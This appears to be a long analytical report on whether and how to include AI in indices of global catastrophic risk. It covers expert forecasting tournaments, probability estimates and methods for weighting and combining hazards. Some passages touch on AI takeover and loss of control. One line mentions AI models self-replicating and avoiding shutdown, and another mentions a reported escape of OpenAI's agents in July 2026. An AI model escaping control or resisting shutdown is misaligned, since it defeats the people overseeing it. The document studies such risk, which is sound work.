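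In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner look for the growth rate with the lowest total risk. They find that it is typically above zero and "may easily be high". But if the danger grows faster than the pace of experiments, there can be a speed beyond which more growth adds to the risk, according to a passage from the paper quoted in 2PM's business essay *Strategy* (2026). The model therefore gives reasons against stopping technology altogether, but a government can't use it to determine whether AI development is already too fast.

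*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) concludes instead that faster growth raises the yearly danger of extinction if AI runs the world without reducing existential risks. The two models differ mainly in who controls policy. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that people use their new wealth to buy safety, which people who had lost control of AI might be unable to do.

### Where the balance tips

An invented example shows how the two kinds of risk trade off. Suppose the world faces a 0.2 per cent risk of catastrophe every year for 100 years, followed by a transition that carries a 5 per cent risk but ends the danger if it succeeds. The chance of getting through the 100 years is 0.998 to the power of 100, or 81.9 per cent. Multiplying that by the 95 per cent chance of a safe transition gives 77.8 per cent, so the total risk is 22.2 per cent.

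Now suppose AI halves the wait to 50 years but makes the transition more dangerous:

| Years of waiting | Risk of the transition | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 22.2% |
| 50 | 10% | 18.6% |
| 50 | 14% | 22.2% |
| 50 | 20% | 27.6% |

Faster technological change lowers the total risk if the transition risk is below about 14 per cent and raises it if the transition risk is higher. Someone could therefore accept that AI doubles the transition risk, from 5 to 10 per cent, and still favour going faster without contradiction.

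The break-even point depends heavily on the yearly risk. At 1 per cent a year, moving faster would be worthwhile unless the transition risk rose above 43 per cent. At 0.02 per cent a year, the limit would be only 5.9 per cent, which leaves almost no room for haste. People who think the present world is very dangerous therefore have more reason to want a fast transition, which explains much of the disagreement between those who mainly fear nuclear war and those who mainly fear AI.

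The example also assumes that the yearly risk stays the same when technology speeds up. If AI doubled that risk to 0.4 per cent by helping attackers or unsettling nuclear rivals, 50 years of waiting would be as dangerous as the original 100. The shorter wait would then have no benefit to offset a riskier transition.

### Scoring speed in an index

To score speed as a danger, an assessor would have to measure separately how much AI speeds up dangerous technologies and protective ones, because an average for all technology would hide the difference between them. One practical measure would be the time from the first demonstration of a new kind of attack to when most hospitals or power companies have a defence against it. If that time grew as AI improved, it would be evidence that speed was adding to the danger.

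The assessor would also need to know how much a faster transition adds to its risk, but there is very little evidence on this. AI companies could help by publishing how long they test each model before release and how many serious incidents follow. If models tested for less time had more incidents, that would suggest that haste is dangerous, though it would not show how dangerous the transition to much more capable AI would be.

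Speed belongs in the separate table of drivers, where it wouldn't be double counted. Whether AI appears to raise or lower risk can also depend on the period an index covers. In the example above, the risk over the next 30 years, the period RAND assessed, is 5.8 per cent. If AI brought the transition forward to year 25 without making it riskier, the transition would fall within that period and the 30-year risk would rise to 9.6 per cent. Over the full century, however, the risk would drop from 22.2 to 9.6 per cent. An assessor who scores speed should therefore publish a figure for both periods, because a 30-year index alone would show AI as a new danger even though it had made the century safer.

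## What do experts' probability estimates show?

Nobody can measure the real yearly risks, so the examples so far used invented ones. Assessors who want actual numbers have to ask people for estimates. The most thorough attempt to estimate the risks from AI and other dangers on one scale is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022 and reported on in 2023.

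### The persuasion tournament

The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Some of the institute's summaries swap the two numbers, but 88 superforecasters answered the questions on AI, so there must have been more than 80. The experts included specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biology and existential risk in general. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them with fellow superforecasters or fellow experts, and finally joined mixed groups before forecasting again.

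The institute defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000. It couldn't wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts, so for dates after 2030 it rewarded participants for correctly predicting what the others would say. It also gave prizes for well-argued written explanations. It asked about catastrophic pathogens in separate surveys, without group discussion, in case the debate gave someone dangerous ideas.

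The median estimates for 2100 were:

| Cause | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Extinction, superforecasters | Extinction, specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Pathogens | 1.8% | 0.012% | 1.01% |
| Any cause | 9.05% | 1% | 6% |

The specialists put the chance of a catastrophe from AI at 12 per cent, from nuclear weapons at 8 per cent and from any cause at 20 per cent. The AI figure comes from a summary that Rose Hadshar wrote with the Forecasting Research Institute, and the total comes from the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

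The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were nearly twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but that AI was five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. The order of the two dangers in an index based on these estimates therefore depends on how the assessor defines a catastrophe.

The specialists' column is harder to use as a ranking because a different group estimated each risk. The extinction figures come from 29 AI specialists, 13 nuclear specialists and only seven specialists in biological risk. AI may rank first in that column because it is more dangerous, or because the AI specialists who took part were more pessimistic than the nuclear specialists.

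Adding the AI and pathogen rows could also count some of the risk twice. Bridget Williams, who wrote up the biological results with the institute, found that specialists gave higher overall estimates for pathogens than superforecasters did, though the two groups largely agreed about laboratory leaks and biological weapons. She suggests that the specialists may have been thinking of other routes, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen.

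The probabilities didn't determine what participants thought most worth funding. When the institute asked how they would divide an extra 10,000 dollars, or the time of 100 new researchers, both groups gave AI the largest share. At the end of the tournament, superforecasters gave nuclear risk the largest share only when asked to divide 50 billion dollars in a world that spent nothing on any of these risks. Hadshar attributes this to their view that existing spending on AI risk was too low.

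### Toby Ord's ranking

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2120 at about one in six. His estimates were 10 per cent for AI, 3.3 per cent for engineered pathogens and 0.1 per cent for nuclear war. Ord warned readers not to treat the numbers as precise or completely objective, since he meant them only to show the right order of magnitude.

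The estimates in Hadshar's table don't support her claim that Ord and the superforecasters agree about the ratios between dangers, if not about their size. Ord's estimate for AI is 100 times his estimate for nuclear war, while the superforecasters' is five times theirs. Ord considers engineered pathogens 33 times as dangerous as nuclear war, while the superforecasters consider them about a seventh as dangerous.

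Part of the gap exists because the estimates cover different outcomes. Ord counts anything that destroys humanity's long-term potential, which would include a permanent loss of control that left billions of people alive. Tournament participants who gave low estimates argued that killing everyone would be extremely difficult and that an AI system would gain little by hunting down people in remote places. RAND's extinction study supports the point about difficulty, but neither point addresses whether people could permanently lose control. Daniel Holz's personal estimate is for loss of control, which doesn't require any deaths.

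Beside the tournament's figures for extinction from AI, Hadshar lists other estimates. The lowest is James Fodor's, at 0.0005 per cent by 2120, and the highest is 5.8 per cent by 2070, from the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund. The highest is more than 10,000 times the lowest, and differences in definition and period can't explain much of that gap.

### Why argument changed so few minds

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed account of the tournament, reports that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. Some participants blamed the format. In comments on the institute's announcement, one recalled waiting more than a week for feedback and forgetting the original reasoning by the time it came. Another commenter pointed out that 51 per cent of the experts had dropped out, compared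 with 19 per cent of the superforecasters.

The Forecasting Research Institute tried again with a smaller group in April and May 2023, bringing together 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes this work. The concerned participants put the risk from AI by 2100 at about 25 per cent and the sceptics at 0.1 per cent, a 250-fold difference. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, discusses the results in an interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*.

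Karger rejects the idea that the two sides disagreed because they had never properly listened to each other. Participants spent 50 to 100 hours on the subject and came to understand the opposing arguments, but they hardly changed their views.

Another possibility was that the participants expected different things to happen in the next few years, in which case events would soon resolve the disagreement. The institute asked them how their estimates would change if particular events happened by 2030. The answer to even the most useful question was expected to close only about one percentage point of the 25-point gap.

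The sceptics said their estimate would rise from 0.1 to 1 per cent if an independent body such as METR concluded that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. They gave such a conclusion only about a 1 per cent chance by 2030. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 met only part of that description.

Karger thinks the disagreement comes mainly from longer-term expectations and general views of the world. Both sides thought it about 90 per cent likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people in nearly all economically important work. Over the next 1,000 years, the concerned group saw a 40 per cent chance of a very bad outcome, such as extinction or the loss of half the population along with a large fall in wellbeing. The sceptics' estimate was close, at 30 per cent. They evidently expected any disaster to take much longer, so their 0.1 per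 cent estimate was not a judgement that AI is harmless. The 1,000-year estimates are little help, though, to someone compiling an index for this century.

The tournament also gave some evidence of a difference in worldview. People who gave high estimates for AI tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and pathogens too, perhaps because they think civilisation is fragile. An assessor could partly correct for this by comparing each person's AI estimate with their nuclear estimate. If someone gives 10 per cent for both, the AI estimate may reflect general pessimism more than special concern about AI.

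### How the short-term forecasts turned out

By 2025, the institute could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions against what had happened. It gives the results in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*. Both groups had underestimated AI, and the superforecasters had done so by more. The table shows the probability that each group had given to the result that occurred:

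| AI result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The specialists' better forecasts of AI progress don't show that they are more likely to be right about extinction, because they did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. The specialists expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. The specialists were also further off on the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. They may have expected faster technical progress in general, which was right for AI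 but wrong for climate technology.

The two groups were about equally accurate across all the resolved questions. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than simply assuming that nothing would change or that existing trends would continue. The institute found no significant correlation between a person's accuracy on these questions and their estimate of any long-term risk. The results are a good reason to distrust the superforecasters' dates for AI progress, but they don't show which group's estimate of catastrophic risk is better.

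A later study, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, found that experts also underestimated AI progress in biology. The median expert put the chance of a large epidemic caused by people at 0.3 per cent a year, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Experts and superforecasters did not expect this until 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model reached that level within months of the survey.

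This study is unusually relevant to an index because it estimates how much AI amplifies a risk. If the experts still hold to their answers, they believe AI now adds 1.2 percentage points to the yearly risk. But most of them thought the condition they were asked to imagine was years away, and people may answer differently once it has arrived. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues also found no clear sign that AI helped novices complete the practical work. And a large epidemic could kill far less than a tenth of humanity.

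### When AI arrives and what it does

Forecasting that very capable AI will arrive soon is different from forecasting catastrophe, although people often cite the two together. In the follow-up with 22 people, the two sides nearly agreed about the arrival of very capable AI by 2100, but their estimates of the danger differed by a factor of 250.

The arrival of artificial general intelligence still affects the estimates. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to suppose that it had arrived by 2070. The superforecasters who answered raised their median for extinction by 2100 from 0.225 to 1 per cent, and the AI specialists raised theirs from 2 to 6 per cent. By their own reasoning, the superforecasters should worry more if AI progresses faster than they expected. But when both groups assumed arrival by 2070, the specialists' median was still six times as high.

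In 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. Respondents gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. In the previous year's survey, the date was 2060. DailyAI quotes the group as reporting a median probability of 5 per cent or more for extinction or a similarly bad outcome. Between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave such an outcome at least a 10 per cent chance, depending on the question's wording.

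About two-thirds of these researchers thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group gave at least a 5 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome. People therefore misread these results if they quote the 5 per cent figure as evidence that AI researchers expect disaster, or the optimism as evidence that they see no danger.

### Who answers

The tournament's experts were not a random sample of their fields. The institute recruited some of them through organisations that work on existential risk. About 42 per cent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. Many people in that movement regard AI as one of the world's most important problems. Williams says the biological specialists should not be taken as representative and were probably more worried than people at an ordinary health security conference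 would be.

The superforecasters may be unrepresentative too. Samotsvety, a separate group of forecasters with a very strong record, put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25 per cent. A takeover might not kill a tenth of humanity, so this estimate isn't directly comparable with the superforecasters' 2.13 per cent, but it shows that skilled forecasters don't always give low estimates.

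*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts had little exposure to basic ideas in AI safety, and that those who knew least about it were the least worried. Learning the arguments may make people more concerned, but people who are already concerned also have more reason to read about AI safety. A single survey can't separate these explanations. An experiment could, by giving some AI researchers the main arguments on both sides and comparing their estimates with those of colleagues who hadn't read them.

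The most recent survey, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), questioned national security experts, including former senior officials and retired military officers. It was published on 2 September with support from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. A majority of the experts thought the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe was at or above the level they would tolerate to keep pursuing global leadership in AI. The result depends on how much risk they would accept as well as how much they see. An expert who puts the chance at 1 per cent but would accept only 0.5 per cent belongs to that majority, while one who puts it at 10 per cent and would accept 20 does not. Like the World Economic Forum's severity scores, the result can't be converted into a probability.

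### What they are asked

Small changes in a question can produce very different answers. AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to do every task and, separately, when they would be able to do every occupation. These are almost the same thing, yet respondents gave a 50 per cent chance of the first by 2047 and of the second only by 2116.

The effect can be far larger for very small probabilities. When the institute asked members of the public for the odds of extinction, such as one in a thousand, instead of a percentage, their estimates were about a million times lower. One likely reason is that percentages make people think of numbers between 1 and 99. An employee of the institute thought the effect would be weaker in the tournament, because many experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are used to probabilities. A critic replied that an effect a thousand times weaker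 would still greatly change the results. Karger accepts the general problem, saying that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains".

Asking people to name their worries, rather than to estimate a probability, gives yet another picture. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a University College London survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers and concludes that existential danger is not their main worry. This is compatible with the AI Impacts result, because a researcher might estimate a 5 per cent chance of extinction but still name disinformation first when asked what worries them.

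### What would prove a forecaster right?

Weather forecasters can check hundreds of forecasts against what happened and learn whether it rains three days in ten when they say "30 per cent". Nobody can check estimates of extinction risk this way. *The Extinction Tournament*, a commentary on the results, asks who will have been right if AI hasn't killed everyone by 2100. In that case, someone who started out equally inclined to believe the specialists' 3 per cent and the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent should raise their confidence in the superforecasters from 50 to only 50.7 per cent.

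The institute instead rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts, but this doesn't solve the problem. Participants who did this well tended to give lower estimates of risk. The five AI specialists who scored best put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 3 per cent, compared with 12 per cent for AI specialists as a whole. Assessors should prefer the lower numbers if people who are good at predicting others' forecasts are also more accurate about the distant future, but there is little evidence that they are. The superforecasters' advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, whom they may have known better.

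*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* gives some evidence on real long-range forecasts. Accuracy fell faster over time on topics where experts had no short-run advantage. The study also found that experts' overall advantage would have disappeared if a nuclear war had occurred before 2022. This matters for a catastrophe index, which covers rare events, because one such event can reverse the assessment of a whole set of forecasts.

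### Do nuclear estimates have the same faults?

Defenders of the AI estimates can reply that estimates of nuclear war are no better, and that nobody removes nuclear war from an index for that reason. The Forecasting Research Institute's account of the tournament's nuclear questions largely supports this. Only 13 nuclear specialists answered the main questions. Forecasters disagreed about whether to count Hiroshima and Nagasaki as zero, one or two relevant events, and one team noted that this choice could change the answer tenfold or more. They also disagreed about how close past false alarms had come to causing war. Some doubted the models of nuclear winter, partly because many of the researchers who make them have campaigned for arms control.

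Nuclear specialists' median estimate of the probability of extinction from nuclear causes was seven times the superforecasters' median, and AI specialists' median for extinction from AI was eight times the superforecasters'. Anyone who rejects the AI estimates because of this disagreement should therefore reject the nuclear estimates too.

The reply is weaker for catastrophes that humanity would survive. The two groups' estimates for these differed only twofold on nuclear weapons (8 per cent against 4), but nearly sixfold on AI. For nuclear war, forecasters could start from existing arsenals and known false alarms, and argue about how often leaders would use the weapons and what would follow. For AI, they also had to judge whether the dangerous systems would exist, what those systems would do, who would give them access and to what.

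Researchers have since improved on the earlier nuclear estimates. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* asked 110 specialists and 41 superforecasters how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least 10 million people by 2045, a smaller disaster and a nearer date than in the earlier estimates. It also asked how particular policies would change the risk, which is more useful to a government than a single total. The same design would suit AI, particularly if researchers drew the specialists from outside the existential risk community and tested each question as both odds and percentages.

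The two sets of catastrophe estimates don't yet show whether AI or nuclear weapons are the greater danger. The tournament's medians for nuclear weapons run from 4 to 8 per cent, within the range for AI of about 2 to 12 per cent.

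## How much weight should AI get?

Even if forecasters agreed on the probability of an AI catastrophe, an assessor would still have to combine it with the estimates for other dangers, and the method can affect the index as much as the probability does. Under the simplest method, a plain average, adding AI makes the world look safer if its estimate is below the average of the others.

### How to build a calculated index

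The standard guide to building a calculated index, or "composite indicator", is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), which the OECD wrote with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC). Of its ten steps, the ones that matter most for AI are choosing the components, putting them on a common scale, weighting them, combining them, and testing how much the result depends on these choices.

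The OECD advises index builders to define their subject first, because "what is badly defined is likely to be badly measured", and to start from what they want to measure rather than from the data they have. An index of human-made catastrophe therefore needs a threshold for catastrophe and a rule about amplifiers before anyone adds numbers to it.

Warheads, degrees of warming and computer break-ins have no unit in common, so the builder of an index has to convert them to one scale. A popular method subtracts the lowest value on record and divides by the range. Suppose the yearly number of serious AI incidents has varied between 10 and 60. A year with 35 incidents then scores 50 out of 100. If the next year brings 110 incidents, the range widens and the earlier year's score drops to 25, even though its incident count is the same. The method works well enough for measures that stay within a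 familiar range, but measures of AI risk may not stay within one.

Index builders can derive weights from statistics, opinion polls or expert panels, but the OECD regards all weights as "essentially value judgements". In one method, which works for up to about a dozen components, each expert divides a fixed number of points among them. The Doomsday Clock's board could do this with its four subjects and publish the average weights, so that readers would know how much weight AI receives.

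### INFORM and the hazards it leaves out

The INFORM Risk Index shows how these steps work in practice. It scores 191 countries out of 10 for the risk of a humanitarian crisis that would overwhelm their ability to respond. INFORM is a partnership of UN agencies, donors and research bodies. The UN Development Programme has coordinated it since January 2026, and the JRC leads its scientific work.

The formula in INFORM's *Methodology* multiplies three scores and takes the cube root:

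Risk = (hazard and exposure × vulnerability × lack of coping capacity)^(1/3)

A country with scores of 8, 4 and 2 would have a risk of 4, the cube root of 8 × 4 × 2. If any score is zero, the risk is zero. That makes sense here, because a cyclone harms nobody if it strikes where nobody lives. The same rule wouldn't suit a list of separate dangers. Nuclear war can happen without AI, so an AI score of zero shouldn't cancel the nuclear risk.

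INFORM gives natural and human-induced hazards equal weight, but its human-induced category is narrow. In *Index for Risk Management INFORM Concept and Methodology Report*, Marin-Ferrer, Vernaccini and Poljansek (2017) count industrial accidents, terrorism and civil war among human-made hazards, but they score only armed conflict within countries. They leave out wars between countries, arguing that these have become rare since the Cold War and are usually short and confined to remote borders. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 began a war that has been neither short nor confined to a remote border.

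*JRC Statistical Audit of the INFORM Risk index* (Lagüera González and Smallenbroek, 2024) examined the 2024 edition, which had much the same scope. All three human hazard indicators concerned conflict within countries, so the index had no entry for nuclear war or AI. It listed epidemics under natural hazards, with indicators for how diseases spread but none for whether somebody released them.

These omissions matter less for INFORM's own purpose. The Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Ten years of INFORM* reports that human factors such as conflict and displacement drive more than 70 per cent of the crises that INFORM tracks. An aid agency can therefore learn a good deal from data on civil wars, but the same data are of very little use for estimating the chance of a global catastrophe.

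The 2025/2026 edition of the Global Governance Forum's *Global Catastrophic Risk Index* combines 109 indicators for 163 countries in eight categories, including health, education and the business climate. AI has no category of its own, but the accompanying text describes it as amplifying other problems, such as inequality and the spread of autonomous weapons. The index ranks Yemen as most at risk and Norway as least. The ranking plausibly reflects how well countries would cope with a crisis, but good government in Norway does little to stop a nuclear war elsewhere or to control an AI system that a foreign company has built.

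AI is missing from both indices partly because of a lack of data. Every data set in INFORM is meant to be reliable, openly available, consistent over time and global in coverage. Nobody has such data on AI catastrophes, either for individual countries or for the world as a whole. But leaving out a risk because it is hard to measure in effect gives it a weight of zero, and the OECD warns that ignoring aspects that are hard to measure can lead to bad policy.

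### Equal weight is not equal influence

The 2024 audit also found a problem that would affect any index with an AI component. INFORM gives natural and human hazards equal weight in its combined hazard score, but Lagüera González and Smallenbroek found that the score reflects 86 per cent of the variation between countries in human hazards and only 45 per cent of that in natural hazards. A country's place on the combined scale therefore depends mainly on conflict.

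Something similar would happen in a yearly index for the whole world. Suppose AI and climate change have equal weights, but the AI score rises by ten points a year and the climate score by one. AI would contribute ten times as much as climate change to the index's yearly movement, so readers who followed the index from year to year would mostly see changes in the AI score.

### When adding a danger lowers the index

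Suppose an assessor scores nuclear war at 70 out of 100, climate change at 60 and biological threats at 50, and the index is their average, 60. Adding AI at 40 lowers the index to 55, which makes the world look safer even though the first three dangers are unchanged and there is now a fourth. Adding AI at 80 instead raises the index to 65.

This happens because an average describes the typical danger on the list. Adding a danger that is milder than the others makes the typical danger milder. Adding asteroid impacts at 5 to the original three would reduce the index to 46. An assessor who wants the index to show how much danger the world faces in total needs a different way to combine the scores:

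| Way of combining the scores | Without AI | With AI at 40 | With AI at 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 60 | 55 | 65 |
| Geometric mean | 59.4 | 53.8 | 64.0 |
| Reversed geometric mean | 60.9 | 56.4 | 66.9 |
| Average of the three highest | 60 | 60 | 70 |
| Highest score only | 70 | 70 | 80 |
| Sum | 180 | 220 | 260 |

The geometric mean multiplies the scores and takes a root, which pulls the result towards the lower scores. INFORM's developers wanted the worst hazards to count for more, so in several parts of the index they reverse the scores, take the geometric mean and reverse the result. The table shows a simple version of this method, without the slight shift INFORM applies to the scores to avoid zeros. Reversing the scores reduces the problem with AI but doesn't remove it.

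The audit gives a real example of how averaging can hide danger. Japan's natural hazard score, the highest of any country, is only 8.3, although four of its seven component scores are above nine. Lagüera González and Smallenbroek suggest that INFORM could try using only each country's three highest hazards. Under that rule, adding a danger can never lower the index, but an AI score of 40 would have no effect, and neither would a rise from 40 to 49. This drawback is greater when only the highest score counts, as when INFORM chooses between current and projected conflict.

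Averages also let a lower score for one danger offset a higher score for another. The OECD points out that the weights set the rate of exchange, whatever their makers intended. With four equal weights, a fall in AI from 40 to 20 would cancel a rise in nuclear war from 70 to 90, yet few people would consider those two worlds equally dangerous. A sum has the same property, but it at least rises when the assessor adds a danger.

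### Combining probabilities

An assessor who has a probability for each catastrophe can calculate the chance that at least one happens. Adding a danger can't reduce that chance. Suppose that, over some fixed period, the probability is 4 per cent for nuclear war, 1 per cent for climate change and 3 per cent for biological threats. Suppose also that the three are independent, so that one happening doesn't change the probability of the others. The chance of avoiding all three is 0.96 × 0.99 × 0.97, or 92.2 per cent, so the chance of at least one is 7.8 per cent.

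AI changes this total by very different amounts, depending on its role and its probability:

| How the assessor enters AI | Total risk |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 7.8% |
| As a separate risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| As a separate risk of 10% | 17.0% |
| As an amplifier that raises nuclear and biological risk by a quarter | 9.5% |
| As that amplifier, and again as a separate AI risk of 1.75% | 11.1% |

The last row counts the same risk twice. A one-quarter increase takes nuclear risk from 4 to 5 per cent and biological risk from 3 to 3.75 per cent, a total increase of 1.75 percentage points. The separate AI entry then adds those points again.

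If the nuclear and biological figures stay at 4 and 3 per cent and AI is entered separately at 1.75 per cent, the total is 9.4 per cent. Adding the increases to the nuclear and biological rows instead gives almost the same total.

Even careful experts could easily count the same risk twice. A nuclear specialist might raise an estimate because of AI in early-warning systems, and a biologist might do the same because of AI's help with pathogens. An AI specialist who had seen neither estimate would then count both dangers again under AI. The assessor can prevent this by telling each group in advance whether its figure should include AI's effects.

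Checking the finished scores for overlap is less reliable. Index builders often look for components that rise and fall together, because measuring the same thing twice doubles its weight. But closely correlated components may measure different things. The OECD gives the example of the share of firms that use the internet and the share that have a website, which had a correlation of 0.88 in 2003. AI and nuclear risk could likewise rise together because the assessor has counted the same danger twice, or because worsening international relations increase both.

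### What linked risks do to the total

Real catastrophes aren't independent. If they tend to happen together, the chance of at least one is lower than the 7.8 per cent calculated by assuming independence. It could be as low as 4 per cent, if the climate and biological catastrophes happened only in futures that also had a nuclear war, or as high as 8 per cent, if no two could happen together. The 7.8 per cent figure is therefore close to the maximum. Adding a separate AI risk of 10 per cent raises the limits to 10 and 18 per cent.

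So assuming independence doesn't understate this total by much as long as each estimate already allows for the other dangers, but often it won't. If the nuclear specialist assumed a stable climate, and drought and migration would really raise the nuclear risk from 4 to 5 per cent, the total should be 8.8 per cent. Such omissions probably explain why links between dangers made so much difference to Daniel Holz's "doomsday equation".

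The total also doesn't measure the chance of several catastrophes at once. Suppose a climate catastrophe would raise the chance of nuclear war from 4 to 30 per cent. The chance of at least one catastrophe would still be 7.8 per cent, because the extra wars would happen only after a climate catastrophe had already occurred. But the chance of both would rise from 0.04 to about 0.3 per cent. Survivors of one catastrophe might not survive a second, so an index of extinction risk should also report the chance of both.

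### Equality, expected harm or evidence

An index that combines probabilities doesn't need weights, because a more likely danger already adds more to the total. But it doesn't distinguish a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity from one that kills everyone. An assessor who wants to reflect severity, or who has only scores rather than probabilities, needs some basis for choosing weights.

Equal weights are easy to explain, and they stop an assessor from openly favouring one danger. Holz has said that the Clock's board treats its dangers equally. But AI's weight then depends on how the assessor divides the list. If the list is nuclear war, climate change, biological threats and AI, each gets 25 per cent. If the assessor splits AI into misuse, accidents and loss of control, the list has six entries and AI's share doubles to 50 per cent.

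Splitting has the opposite effect in a survey where each person picks one danger. In the World Economic Forum's question about 2026, 14 per cent of respondents chose disinformation, AI or cyber insecurity, but the three ranked fifth, eighth and ninth. Nobody knows how many of the people who chose disinformation or cyber insecurity had AI in mind.

Weighting by expected harm means multiplying each danger's probability by the damage it would do. This is the most natural basis for someone trying to save lives, but AI's probability is uncertain, so its weight is too. If all four catastrophes would be equally deadly, the earlier figures for the other three dangers give AI a weight of 6 per cent at a probability of 0.5 per cent, and 56 per cent at a probability of 10 per cent. If an AI catastrophe would be twice as deadly as the others, those weights rise to 11 and 71 per cent.

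Weighting scores by expected harm can also double count in a subtler way. If an assessor gave nuclear war 70 out of 100 because it is fairly likely and extremely deadly, the score already reflects expected harm, and the weighting would count the same judgement again.

The third basis is the quality of the evidence. An assessor might give AI a weight of 10 per cent and the other dangers 30 per cent each, because RAND gave the evidence on AI a low rating. With AI at 80, the index would then be 62 instead of 65. This limits the effect of a speculative number on the index and gives specialists a reason to collect better data.

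Weighting AI by the quality of its evidence has a drawback, because poor evidence doesn't make a danger smaller. The OECD cautions that weighting by data quality can favour whatever is easiest to measure. Better evidence can also lower the index without showing that anything is safer. Suppose AI scores 40 and has a weight of 10 per cent, which makes the index 58. Better research then confirms the score of 40, so the assessor raises AI's weight to 25 per cent, and the index falls to 55.

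INFORM makes better use of information about data quality by publishing it beside the result. Its "Lack of Reliability Index" scores each country from 0 to 10 according to how much of its data is missing or out of date, with an extra penalty for countries in serious conflict, where collecting data is hard. Marin-Ferrer and colleagues explain that this lets them keep such countries in the index while warning users about the figures. An AI entry could carry the same kind of warning without the assessor having to reduce its weight.

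### Turning a wide range into one number

An assessor who has to print a single figure for AI also needs a rule for summarising the range. Suppose the assessor believes that the probability lies between 0.5 and 10 per cent and spreads that belief evenly on a logarithmic scale. A value between 1 and 2 per cent is then as likely as one between 4 and 8 per cent, because each range's upper limit is double its lower one. The mean is 3.2 per cent and the median is 2.2 per cent, while the midpoint of the range is 5.25 per cent.

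Adding these figures to those for the other three dangers gives totals of 10.7, 9.9 and 12.7 per cent. The mean and the median summarise the same beliefs differently. The midpoint is the mean of a different belief, in which 9 to 10 per cent is as likely as 1 to 2 per cent, so it is not a neutral summary.

The mean is the right choice if the spread represents one assessor's uncertainty and the aim is to calculate the chance of a catastrophe. A 10 per cent risk contributes 20 times as much to that chance as a 0.5 per cent risk, and the mean reflects this. The median is better for describing what a typical expert thinks. If nine experts say 2 per cent and one says 50, the mean is 6.8 per cent, which is not close to any of their estimates.

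Very low estimates also reduce the median by a much larger proportion than the mean. If the assessor extended the bottom of the range to 0.0005 per cent, James Fodor's estimate for extinction, the median would fall from 2.2 to 0.07 per cent. The mean would fall only from 3.2 to 1.0 per cent, because it depends much more on the top of the range. A sceptic can therefore greatly reduce a published median by persuading the assessor to include tiny probabilities.

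Index builders can test how much such choices matter. Lagüera González and Smallenbroek recalculated INFORM 5,000 times, varying its weights by up to 25 per cent in either direction. They also varied its treatment of missing data and its method of averaging, and concluded that the scores and risk categories were robust. Both work for the JRC, which also leads the science behind INFORM, so the audit wasn't fully independent, but anyone can repeat the test because the data are public.

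An index that includes AI would be much less likely to pass the INFORM test, because the range from 0.5 to 10 per cent is twentyfold, far wider than the variations tested there. In the example with scores, raising AI's weight from 10 to 40 per cent moves the index by six points, from 62 to 68, if AI scores 80. Raising AI's score from 40 to 80 at a constant weight of 25 per cent moves it by ten points, so a debate about the weight alone would miss the larger source of uncertainty.

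### Four designs

An assessor can leave AI out of the index, put it on a watch list, score it only through its effects on other hazards, or give it its own component covering only loss of control. The best choice depends on what the index is for.

Leaving AI out makes most sense for tracking change over a long period. An index of nuclear, climate and biological danger that keeps the same components can show whether those dangers are growing, and a new component would break the series. The OECD says that constant weights can be justified for tracking a set of variables over time, but that weights for setting priorities need to change. INFORM's *Results and data*, for example, uses a consistent series to show that crisis risk rose worldwide between 2016 and 2025, because growing exposure and vulnerability outweighed countries' improved ability to cope.

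But INFORM has also changed its method, and each time it recalculates at least the previous five years. An assessor who added AI could do the same, or could publish the index both with and without AI for a few years. Readers would then see that a drop from 60 to 55, for example, came from the new method. Comparability is therefore a reason to add AI carefully, but excluding it permanently would need further justification.

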